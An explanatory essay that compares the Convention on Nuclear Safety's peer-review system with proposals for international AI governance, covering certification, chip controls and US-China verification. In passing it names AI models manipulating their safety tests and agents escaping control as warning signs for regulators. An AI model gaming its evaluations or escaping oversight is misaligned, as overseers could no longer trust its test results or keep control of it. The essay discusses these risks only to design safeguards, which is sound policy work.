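In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and about 160,000 people fled. Japan was a party to the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS), and its 2010 national report had asserted that "Japan has ensured implementation of the CNS". The nuclear analyst Mark Hibbs recounts this in *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (2015) and writes that, in retrospect, Japan appears to have fallen short of the treaty's standards, especially on the independence of its regulator (Article 8) and the safe siting of plants (Article 17).

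The next review meeting opened on 4 April 2011, less than four weeks after the Fukushima accident. The parties spent much of the meeting discussing the accident, but their groups still found a high degree of compliance with the treaty.

The Fukushima accident exposed a weakness in any review that starts from a self-assessment. A government whose regulator is too close to the industry is also likely to write a report that misses the problem, and the treaty gives the reviewers no right to inspect. The IAEA sends experts to examine plants and regulators, but through separate, voluntary programmes. Even if the other parties had found the faults at Fukushima, they could not have ordered Japan to correct them.

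Iran has never joined the convention. The IAEA's legal office listed it as a non-party in February 2026, and it was not among the 98 parties in April. Its reactor at Bushehr went back on the grid in November after planned repairs, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. The plant is in an earthquake-prone area, closer to five Arab capitals on the Gulf than to Tehran. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates pressed Iran to join in 2013, when it was the only country running a nuclear power plant outside the convention. A few years earlier, Russian officials had said that Russia might stop helping to build the plant unless Iran joined. Iran does belong to the 1986 conventions on early notification of accidents and on emergency assistance, so its neighbours should at least receive a warning.

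### The Swiss amendment

After Fukushima, Russia and Switzerland proposed making the IAEA's safety standards and expert reviews compulsory. China, India and the United States rejected this as an intrusion on their sovereignty.

Switzerland tried again in December 2013 with an amendment to Article 18. It would have required parties to design and build plants so that an accident would not cause long-term contamination of land outside the site. The controversial part was the requirement that "these objectives shall also be applied to existing plants". European countries overwhelmingly supported the amendment. Countries with older reactors, above all the United States, objected that they would have to close plants because modern safety features would be too expensive or impossible to add.

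Russia also opposed the Swiss proposal, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*. Reactor makers had money at stake too. Some designs keep a melted core inside the reactor vessel, while others catch it underneath, and each company urged its government to make sure the new rule would not favour a competitor.

In April 2014 two-thirds of the parties voting sent the proposal to a special conference, which met in Vienna on 9 February 2015. The treaty allowed the conference to adopt the amendment by a vote of two-thirds of all 77 parties. The *Summary Report* (2015) records that the participants chose to proceed by consensus instead and concluded that they could not reach it. A vote might not have achieved much, because an amendment takes effect only after three-quarters of the parties ratify it, and then binds only those that have. The United States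 could have stayed out and kept its old reactors as they were. The conference's president, Rafael Grossi, warned that a divided vote would create a "two tiered, two speed" system.

The parties unanimously adopted the *Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety* in place of the amendment. It contains three principles:

- New plants should prevent accidents and avoid early or large releases of radioactive material if one happens.
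- Countries should regularly reassess existing plants and make "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements in good time.
- National rules should take the IAEA's standards into account.

The declaration is not legally binding, and its principle on existing plants adds little to Article 6. Hans Wanner, Switzerland's chief nuclear regulator, said that resistance to the amendment was mainly political and that many countries also feared the cost of upgrades. In World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change*, he added that too many countries would have been unable to ratify it for domestic reasons.

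The declaration changed what countries report by asking each party to include planned improvements to existing plants in its national report. The parties reaffirmed the declaration's principles at their 2023 review meeting. This arrangement can't force a government to upgrade a reactor, but the government must explain every three years what it is doing instead.

### Has peer review made plants safer?

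The IAEA's overview says without qualification that peer review helps, because governments examine themselves when they write reports, share good practices and demonstrate their commitment. These reasons describe how the process might help, but none is evidence of fewer faults or accidents.

An independent assessment, GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2010), surveyed the 64 parties for which the treaty was then in force. Half of them replied, and together they ran 404 of the world's 437 power reactors. Nearly all found the treaty useful for safety at home and worldwide. The best evidence came from interviews in which officials pointed to particular changes:

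- Chinese and Pakistani representatives said that the treaty had been influential in making their regulators more independent and effective.
- Questions about the American report led the United States to agree to discuss stricter radiation limits with state governments and plant operators.
- Contacts made at review meetings led Russia and Finland to work on better communication between their plant operators.

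These answers came from governments judging a treaty they belonged to and ran. Half the respondents also complained that the lack of performance measures limited the treaty's usefulness. For example, a country could report its number of unplanned shutdowns or overdue repairs in the same form each time, so that reviewers could see whether it was improving. The parties had already noticed at their 2002 meeting that some reports did not make clear what had changed since the previous one.

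Other efforts make it harder to isolate the treaty's effect. The United States and 20 other countries and organisations spent $1.9 billion to improve safety in countries with Soviet-designed reactors, and the European Union passed its own safety laws. If an Eastern European plant became safer, new equipment may have contributed more than the written questions from peer review.

Severe accidents are also too rare to settle the matter. Suppose that the world would have one every 20 years without peer review and one every 40 years with it. Over the 30 years since the treaty took effect, the expected number $\lambda$ would be 1.5 or 0.75. If accidents are independent, the chance of at most one is

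$$e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda)$$

which gives 56% without peer review and 83% with it. A record of one disaster, at Fukushima, would be unsurprising in either case, even though peer review had halved the risk.

Hibbs thinks the treaty may well have raised standards but says its success "can't really be quantified". The treaty's record fits the view that peer review helps governments that want to improve, and regulators who need support against a ministry or power company at home. Peer review has much less effect on a government that has decided not to pay for a change, as the Swiss found.

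### Proposals to copy nuclear oversight for AI

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) cites the Convention's peer reviews as part of a nuclear safety system that could serve as a blueprint for AI. Cha's *Towards an international regulatory framework for AI safety* (2024) also draws lessons from the IAEA's work on nuclear safety.

Better-known proposals borrow other parts of nuclear governance. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called for an AI equivalent of the IAEA, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested an American licensing body like the one for nuclear plants, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. A treaty like the Convention would require less of governments than an inspectorate, because no foreign official would have to enter a data centre. Governments would therefore accept it more readily, but they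 could also more easily comply only on paper.

Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis object in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) that the nuclear and AI fields are very different. Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. The main objections collected there are that software is harder to monitor than uranium, AI develops faster than institutions respond, private companies lead the work, and governments have no shared view of the danger like the one that followed Hiroshima.

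Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful despite these differences, since it can also show which policies would fail. Some researchers in the review argue that governments that can't check software could still check physical things, especially chips. The difficulty of monitoring AI is also a weaker objection to the Convention's approach, which never relied on inspectors, but it would leave reviewers with few ways to tell whether a national report on AI was true.

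### What would carry over to AI?

A reactor stays in one place, so it is clear which government is responsible for it. Data centres for frontier training are also large and hard to hide, and a host state could report them along with the training runs they support. But when a French company trains a model in an American-owned data centre in the Emirates, each of the three governments could expect another to report.

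Nuclear reviewers know roughly what to look for. The drafters took most of the Convention's duties from safety principles that the IAEA published in 1993, after decades of experience with reactors. Article 18 calls for technology that is "proven by experience or qualified by testing or analysis". A frontier model is new by definition, and governments haven't agreed on how to test one or how much help with a pathogen is too much. AI reviewers could still ask simpler questions, such as who has the power to stop a training run and how many incidents developers reported last year.

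The Convention also assumes that each host state has a regulator with the power to license and inspect. Under a similar convention on AI, the United States would have little to report, since it has only a voluntary accord and a few state disclosure laws. Having to admit this to other governments every few years might push it to create a regulator. Officials from China and Pakistan said the Convention had helped to strengthen theirs. This regular reporting may be the most useful part to copy, because it works even before anyone agrees on technical standards.

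Few countries would be true peers, since almost all frontier training takes place in the United States and China. But countries without frontier developers could contribute expertise, as the UK AI Security Institute already does by testing American models. One meeting would also inform almost every government with less effort than the separate notifications that the no-harm rule might require. At such a meeting, Australia could have asked the United States in front of other governments why OpenAI took almost a month to report the Medicare breach after recording it.

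Competition is a more serious obstacle. A power company gains little by starting its reactor six months before a foreign one, and it has reason to want the worst plants abroad to improve, because a disaster can turn the public against nuclear power everywhere. After Fukushima, Germany decided to close all its reactors. AI developers may also fear the public reaction to a disaster, but a developer that takes more care can lose its lead to one that doesn't. The Swiss amendment failed over the cost of upgrading old plants, even without such a race, so binding limits on frontier training would probably meet stronger resistance.

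Confidential meetings encourage frankness, and some officials told GAO that the meetings had led to fuller national reports. But confidentiality keeps information only from the public, since the other governments are in the room. Hatz describes research on American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, which found that sharing the more complex technologies requires a high degree of trust because each side may reveal sensitive information. A rival would learn from an honest report on an unreleased AI model how far ahead the developer was.

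An AI version of the Convention would also have to meet more often. The treaty allows at most three years between review meetings, and the next is in April 2029. If the computation used in frontier training keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs will grow 125-fold in three years. An AI version could meet every six months, but that would strain smaller countries. Half of those that answered GAO's survey said that a lack of resources already limited their attendance at the nuclear meetings. Escaped agents and stolen weights would need a separate and much faster warning system, like the 1986 notification convention.

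A country that stayed outside an AI treaty would also matter more than one that stays outside the Convention. Iran's absence leaves its neighbours less informed about one reactor, but it doesn't cancel the benefit of safer plants elsewhere. A host state that refused to join an AI treaty could train a model that endangered every member, however well the members had reviewed one another.

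## What international rules would act on the country of origin?

Import rules cannot bind a developer that sells nothing abroad, and peer review cannot force an unwilling government to act. The host state could solve both problems, because it can license a training run, inspect the data centre and punish the developer. Under several proposals made since 2023, countries would agree on what a host state must do, and under some of them, states that refused would face penalties.

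### What such a rule needs

An agreement that lowers catastrophic AI risk at its source would have to do six things:

1. Cover every state able to host dangerous development. For frontier training that is mainly the United States and China, but many more countries could host a developer that adapts an open-weight model.
2. Set a floor for all of them. Equivalence compares countries in pairs, while a floor applies to everyone and lets any country go further, as international bank-capital standards do.
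3. Start before release, and preferably before training.
4. Let other states check that a host is complying.
5. Help governments that want to comply but lack the money or experts.
6. Give unwilling governments a reason to comply.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety does well at imposing duties before an accident happens, and it covers nearly every country with reactors. However, its system for verifying compliance is weak, and it has no way to compel an unwilling government to comply.

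### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states, leaving models and companies to national regulators. The organisation would check whether a state had put the international standards into law and could reliably enforce them.

In one version, each certified state would require three kinds of licence:

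- For a model trained with more than about $10^{24}$ operations, the developer would have to describe the training procedure, data and hardware to the regulator in advance.
- A company training such models would have to show that its systems were secure and that it had obeyed earlier rules.
- A data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips could not rent them to an unlicensed developer. It would also have to account for its chips and report customers who were training frontier models.

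The data-centre licence would help when several governments share responsibility. If a French company wanted to train a model in the Emirates, the data centre there could not begin the training until the company had its licence.

Unlike the European and Californian thresholds, this one is low enough to cover Kimi K2.5. But OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, used about 20 times as many operations as the threshold, so regulators would also have to examine many models that are far from the frontier. Trager and colleagues expect the organisation to adjust the threshold over time.

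Members would bar imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from an uncertified state. They could also refuse to sell chips and other AI inputs to that state. In the strictest version, a country would have to write both restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. Governments tend to free-ride on one another when a treaty violator needs punishing, but these restrictions would apply by default, and governments would have to make an effort to lift them.

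### What certification borrows from aviation, shipping and banking

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well countries supervise their airlines and publishes the results. It cannot ground an aircraft, but the US aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that country's supervision inadequate. China and the European Union have related policies. A government that wants its airlines to fly to these markets therefore has to supervise those airlines properly.

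In shipping, the International Maritime Organization similarly audits member states, and ports can detain or turn away ships from a country that fails to meet key standards. The Financial Action Task Force checks whether a country has laws against money laundering and whether those laws achieve 11 defined outcomes. It puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list.

These bodies also help countries improve. After aviation auditors found problems in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff. The AI organisation could go further and monitor a small state's companies at the state's request, though the state would still have to impose any penalties.

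### Why it gives import rules more force

Certification would pressure the government of country C even if its careless developer exports nothing, because C's other companies would lose customers. If those companies earn $5 billion a year from exports that rely on AI trained in C, and proper regulation would cost the country $1 billion a year, the government would have a reason to regulate the careless developer. Chip controls would pressure the developer too.

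Some evidence supports relying on trade. Trager and colleagues cite a study of international treaties, which found that those enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims.

However, a ban on everything from an uncertified country would also hurt careful companies there, and so would be harder to defend under WTO law. It would be weakest against the countries with the largest AI industries. If the United States lost its certificate, the other members would have to stop using American models in their own hospitals and banks, and few governments would be willing to do that. Trager and colleagues warn that if a key state left the strictest version of the agreement, others might follow until it weakened or collapsed.

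The plan also leaves out AI that a government builds for military or intelligence purposes, so a host state could move its riskiest project into its defence ministry. Because national regulators would inspect the developers, foreigners would have to trust a regulator that might be under pressure from its own government. This arrangement keeps rivals from learning trade secrets, but it is less convincing than an outside inspection. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, similarly observed that a lift certificate signed by the building's owner might be less credible than one signed by an outside inspector.

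### Chips, audits and the power to pause

Belfield proposes four institutions that rely more heavily on chips:

- National regulators would require developers to give notice before a frontier training run, and might later have to approve each run.
- An international agency, modelled on the IAEA, would monitor whether the national systems met common standards.
- Under a Secure Chips Agreement, states without a certified system could not import advanced chips.
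- The United States and its allies would carry out frontier training in a joint public-private project.

The chip agreement would give most countries a strong reason to join, since few can make substitutes. It would have less effect on China, which makes some of its own chips, and could put little pressure on the United States. The joint project might look to China like an attempt to win the AI race, and Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to its final phase.

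Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a conditional AI safety treaty. It would require audits of any model developed with more than a certain amount of computation, and of the developer's security and how the company is run. A network of government AI safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable.

This power is stronger than any in the nuclear convention, but the institutes would have to base their decisions on tests that are still immature. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK institute as saying evaluations cannot yet certify a system as "safe". They also describe a disagreement over who bears the burden of proof. One view is that policymakers need tests that would convince the public a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause. Another is that the developer should have to show its model is safe.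 If the tests are inconclusive, training would continue under the first view and stop under the second.

Governments would also have to agree on the threshold. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set it anywhere from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$ operations. Some add a higher threshold above which only a joint international laboratory could train models, and a few add a third threshold above which all development would be banned.

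### A lighter compact

The Strategic Foresight Group's compact on extreme AI risks asks for much less. According to Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report* (2026), it suggests extra safety measures for models trained with around $10^{26}$ to $10^{27}$ operations, safety tests before release, and a duty to report serious incidents within about 72 hours. GCSP reports that the compact's main author, Sundeep Waslekar, wants these measures to address only the four extreme risks described earlier, without centralised global regulation. At the launch in July, GCSP's director called the compact "a rather light form of regulation", according to ICT4Peace, a foundation that works on technology and peace.

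Governments could probably adopt these measures quickly, because several already use similar ones. GCSP notes that cooperation on civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance also began with narrow, practical steps. But the tests would come too late to prevent accidents during training, and the threshold would not cover a model like Kimi K2.5. Fast incident reports would be more useful for harm that begins inside a company, as the Medicare breach did.

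### How much trust does restraint require?

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a former chair of the Financial Action Task Force's risk group, proposes a pact that would not require the two countries to trust each other. Their governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, or models becoming better at manipulating their tests. If safeguards could not keep up with the approach of dangerous capabilities, developers would have to slow or pause specified work. Perfect checking is impossible, so the aim is to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that both sides comply.

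The RAND model of two racing countries can show how much confidence this takes. In the earlier example with a shared danger cost of 2, a country that holds back gets 7 if its rival also holds back and 3.8 if the rival accelerates. A country that accelerates gets 6.2 or 5. If $q$ is the chance that the rival is holding back, restraint is the better choice when

$$7q+3.8(1-q)>6.2q+5(1-q)$$

which means $q$ must be above 60%. Each government therefore needs reasonable confidence in the other, but not certainty.

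If the danger cost is only 1, even certainty is not enough, because a country that accelerates alone gets 7.2 instead of 7. A penalty could remove this advantage. If inspectors catch cheating with probability $d$ and the penalty is $F$, a country that cheats on a rival that holds back is worse off once $dF>0.2$. The penalty must be above 0.4 if inspectors catch half of all cheats, and above 2 if they catch one in ten.

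Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, are more optimistic and argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. In the RAND model, this is true only if the danger is large enough and each country has enough confidence in the other. The second part of their argument, Just Security's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), calls for limits subject to verification, reporting and independent audit, which would help build that confidence. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, likewise think that better ways to check compliance could widen the range of risks on which the two countries cooperate.

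| Proposal | Coverage | Trigger | Checking | Inducement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | States that trade in civilian AI or its inputs | Licence before training | International audits of states | Import bars, chip controls and technical help |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Developers above a computing threshold | Development above that threshold | Audits of models, security and management | Incentives considered as a supporting measure |
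| Belfield | States that need advanced chips | Notice before a frontier run | International agency and data-centre audits | Access to chips |
| Strategic Foresight Group | Countries that adopt common thresholds | Release, or a serious incident | Safety tests and incident reports | Shared interest in avoiding disaster |
| Wagman | United States and China | Agreed warning signs | Enough to deter cheating | Making cheating costly |
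| Martin and Kelly | United States and China | Frontier development | Reports and independent audits | Each country's own safety |

Certification comes closest to meeting all six needs, mainly because it both helps weak states and puts pressure on unwilling ones. The proposals aimed at the United States and China deal more directly with the hosts that matter most today.

### Participation against strictness

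A stricter minimum standard makes each member safer, but it may drive away a country that the agreement can't work without. Suppose three countries each host developers with a 2% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and the risks are independent. Country A would accept a treaty that cuts its risk by up to 90%, Country B by up to 80%, and Country C by up to 50%.

| Required cut in risk | Members | Yearly chance of catastrophe |
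|---|---|---|
| No treaty | None | 5.9% |
| 50% | A, B and C | 3.0% |
| 80% | A and B | 2.8% |
| 90% | A | 4.2% |
| 80%, with an inducement for C | A, B and C | 1.2% |

In this example, losing C is slightly better than weakening the treaty to keep it. But if developers moved to C to escape the stricter rules and raised C's own risk to 3%, the total under the 80% rule would be 3.8%, and the weaker treaty would be safer. Paying or pressing C to accept the stricter rule works better than either option.

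C's absence matters more when the danger comes from open-weight models, because attackers anywhere could use a model published in C. For that risk, a modest rule may be worth more than a strict one if C would accept only the modest rule.

Arms control offers a precedent for accepting a less strict rule to reach agreement. In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how many inspections a complete ban on nuclear tests would need. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and inspections created opportunities for spying. The 1963 treaty therefore did not ban underground tests. War on the Rocks recommends this example to anyone designing limits on AI, and notes that the inspection dispute was a political disagreement about how much uncertainty each government would accept.

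An AI treaty could similarly cover large data centres, which are visible, and leave out smaller experiments, which are harder to find. Governments would have to consider how dangerous those experiments were. The strictest proposals try to avoid that gap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict both the scale of training and dangerous research, while people keep access to current AI applications. Inspectors would find the research harder to monitor, because a small team can do some of it without a huge data centre.

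### Who should join?

An agreement between the United States and China would cover almost all frontier training. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* counts about two dozen leading laboratories in the two countries, most of them tied to the state, and warns that the opportunity for common rules is closing as commercial networks expand. Such an agreement could start sooner than a global treaty, but other countries exposed to the risk would have no say in how much of it the two accepted. It would also not cover developers elsewhere who adapt open-weight models.

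Critics doubt that the great powers would keep such an agreement, or that they should make one. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. It suggests reconsidering an international monopoly on advanced AI, which would need less intrusive monitoring but could erode national sovereignty. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) object to arms control itself in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, and stress how much AI could add to a state's power. Because being ahead is an advantage, a country gives something up when it accepts limits, but it also has a reason to want its rival limited.

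A coalition of democracies could share sensitive information more easily. Trager and colleagues expect a club of aligned countries to form faster than a global body and to worry less about leaks, but they also expect excluded countries to see the rules as less legitimate and be less willing to follow them. A club without China would leave out one of the two main hosts, and a club without the United States would lack most of the world's AI computing power. Members of either club could still agree on security and build up their regulators, but they could not set a minimum standard for all frontier training.

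Universal membership binds future hosts before they have powerful companies to protect, and it gives every threatened country a voice. *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI developer may cross, with robust enforcement, but governments had not done so by early December. In a large conference that works by consensus, one reluctant host can block a strict rule, as happened with the Swiss amendment on nuclear safety.

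These routes can be combined. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group and adding countries later, with basic standards for everyone and stricter ones among close partners. Incident reporting and limits on dangerous open weights would be good candidates for the basic standards, since a single country outside them can do so much harm. The organisation could reserve board seats for the most advanced AI states to keep them involved, much as the IAEA does for advanced nuclear states.

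### American and Chinese positions in autumn 2026

Fears of catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for a planned meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). But Trump dismissed the threat to human existence as a "hoax" in September. The United States opposed international regulation, arguing that it would harm innovation, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). In November Trump told foreign leaders that AI's bad elements needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

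In the United States, the administration relied on its voluntary accord with AI companies. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. An international certifier would have a similar problem because the United States has no federal licensing system for it to certify.

China has been more willing than the United States to present talks as an achievement. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of a summit, while Washington had issued no matching statement. In each country, several agencies share responsibility for frontier AI, and neither government has settled how its agencies should work together, so the talks could stall even if both leaders wanted a deal. China already requires some safety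 checks before companies deploy highly capable models, but that does not mean it would accept foreign inspectors or a limit on training.

China's position in the AI race also affects which agreements it would sign. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that Beijing will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten to sharply restrict trade to secure a mutual deal. Such a threat could raise the economic cost of refusing, but it could also deepen Chinese suspicion of American safety proposals. China would more easily accept a deal that also limited what the leading country could do.

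Some American researchers favour smaller steps. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to use a September dialogue to define urgent safety concerns and explore sharing research. The think tank IFP recommends joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities, along with preparations for verification.

Other governments are pursuing broader rules. Uuk reports that Finland and Norway led an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, which 20 other countries signed and the EU backed. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, pledged to keep seeking an international agreement despite American resistance. A monitoring body could collect incident reports and train regulators even if the two main host countries did not join, but it would have no authority over developers in those countries.

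### Will agreement come only after a crisis?

Regulation often follows disaster. Founding Fuel's *Why AI needs a new safety architecture* cites financial crises and aircraft accidents, and asks what happens if an AI failure is too large to allow a second chance. Some plans for slowing AI nevertheless assume governments will need a shock before they act. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, argues that one country cannot usefully slow down alone, and sets out a cooperation scenario that begins after a "warning shot".

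Nuclear history gives this view only partial support. Chernobyl led to a safety convention eight years later, but after Fukushima the parties could not agree to strengthen it. The American accord with AI companies followed the 2026 attack on Hugging Face within about two months, but it was voluntary. Public concern alone has not produced a treaty either. In an October poll that josefely cites, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast.

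Waiting for a crisis is especially risky when the crisis itself could be the catastrophe. Even a smaller crisis could leave governments little time to design inspections or decide who must stop training. IFP's proposal for joint preparations would let them settle those details in advance and have a treaty ready if a warning made both leaders willing to sign.
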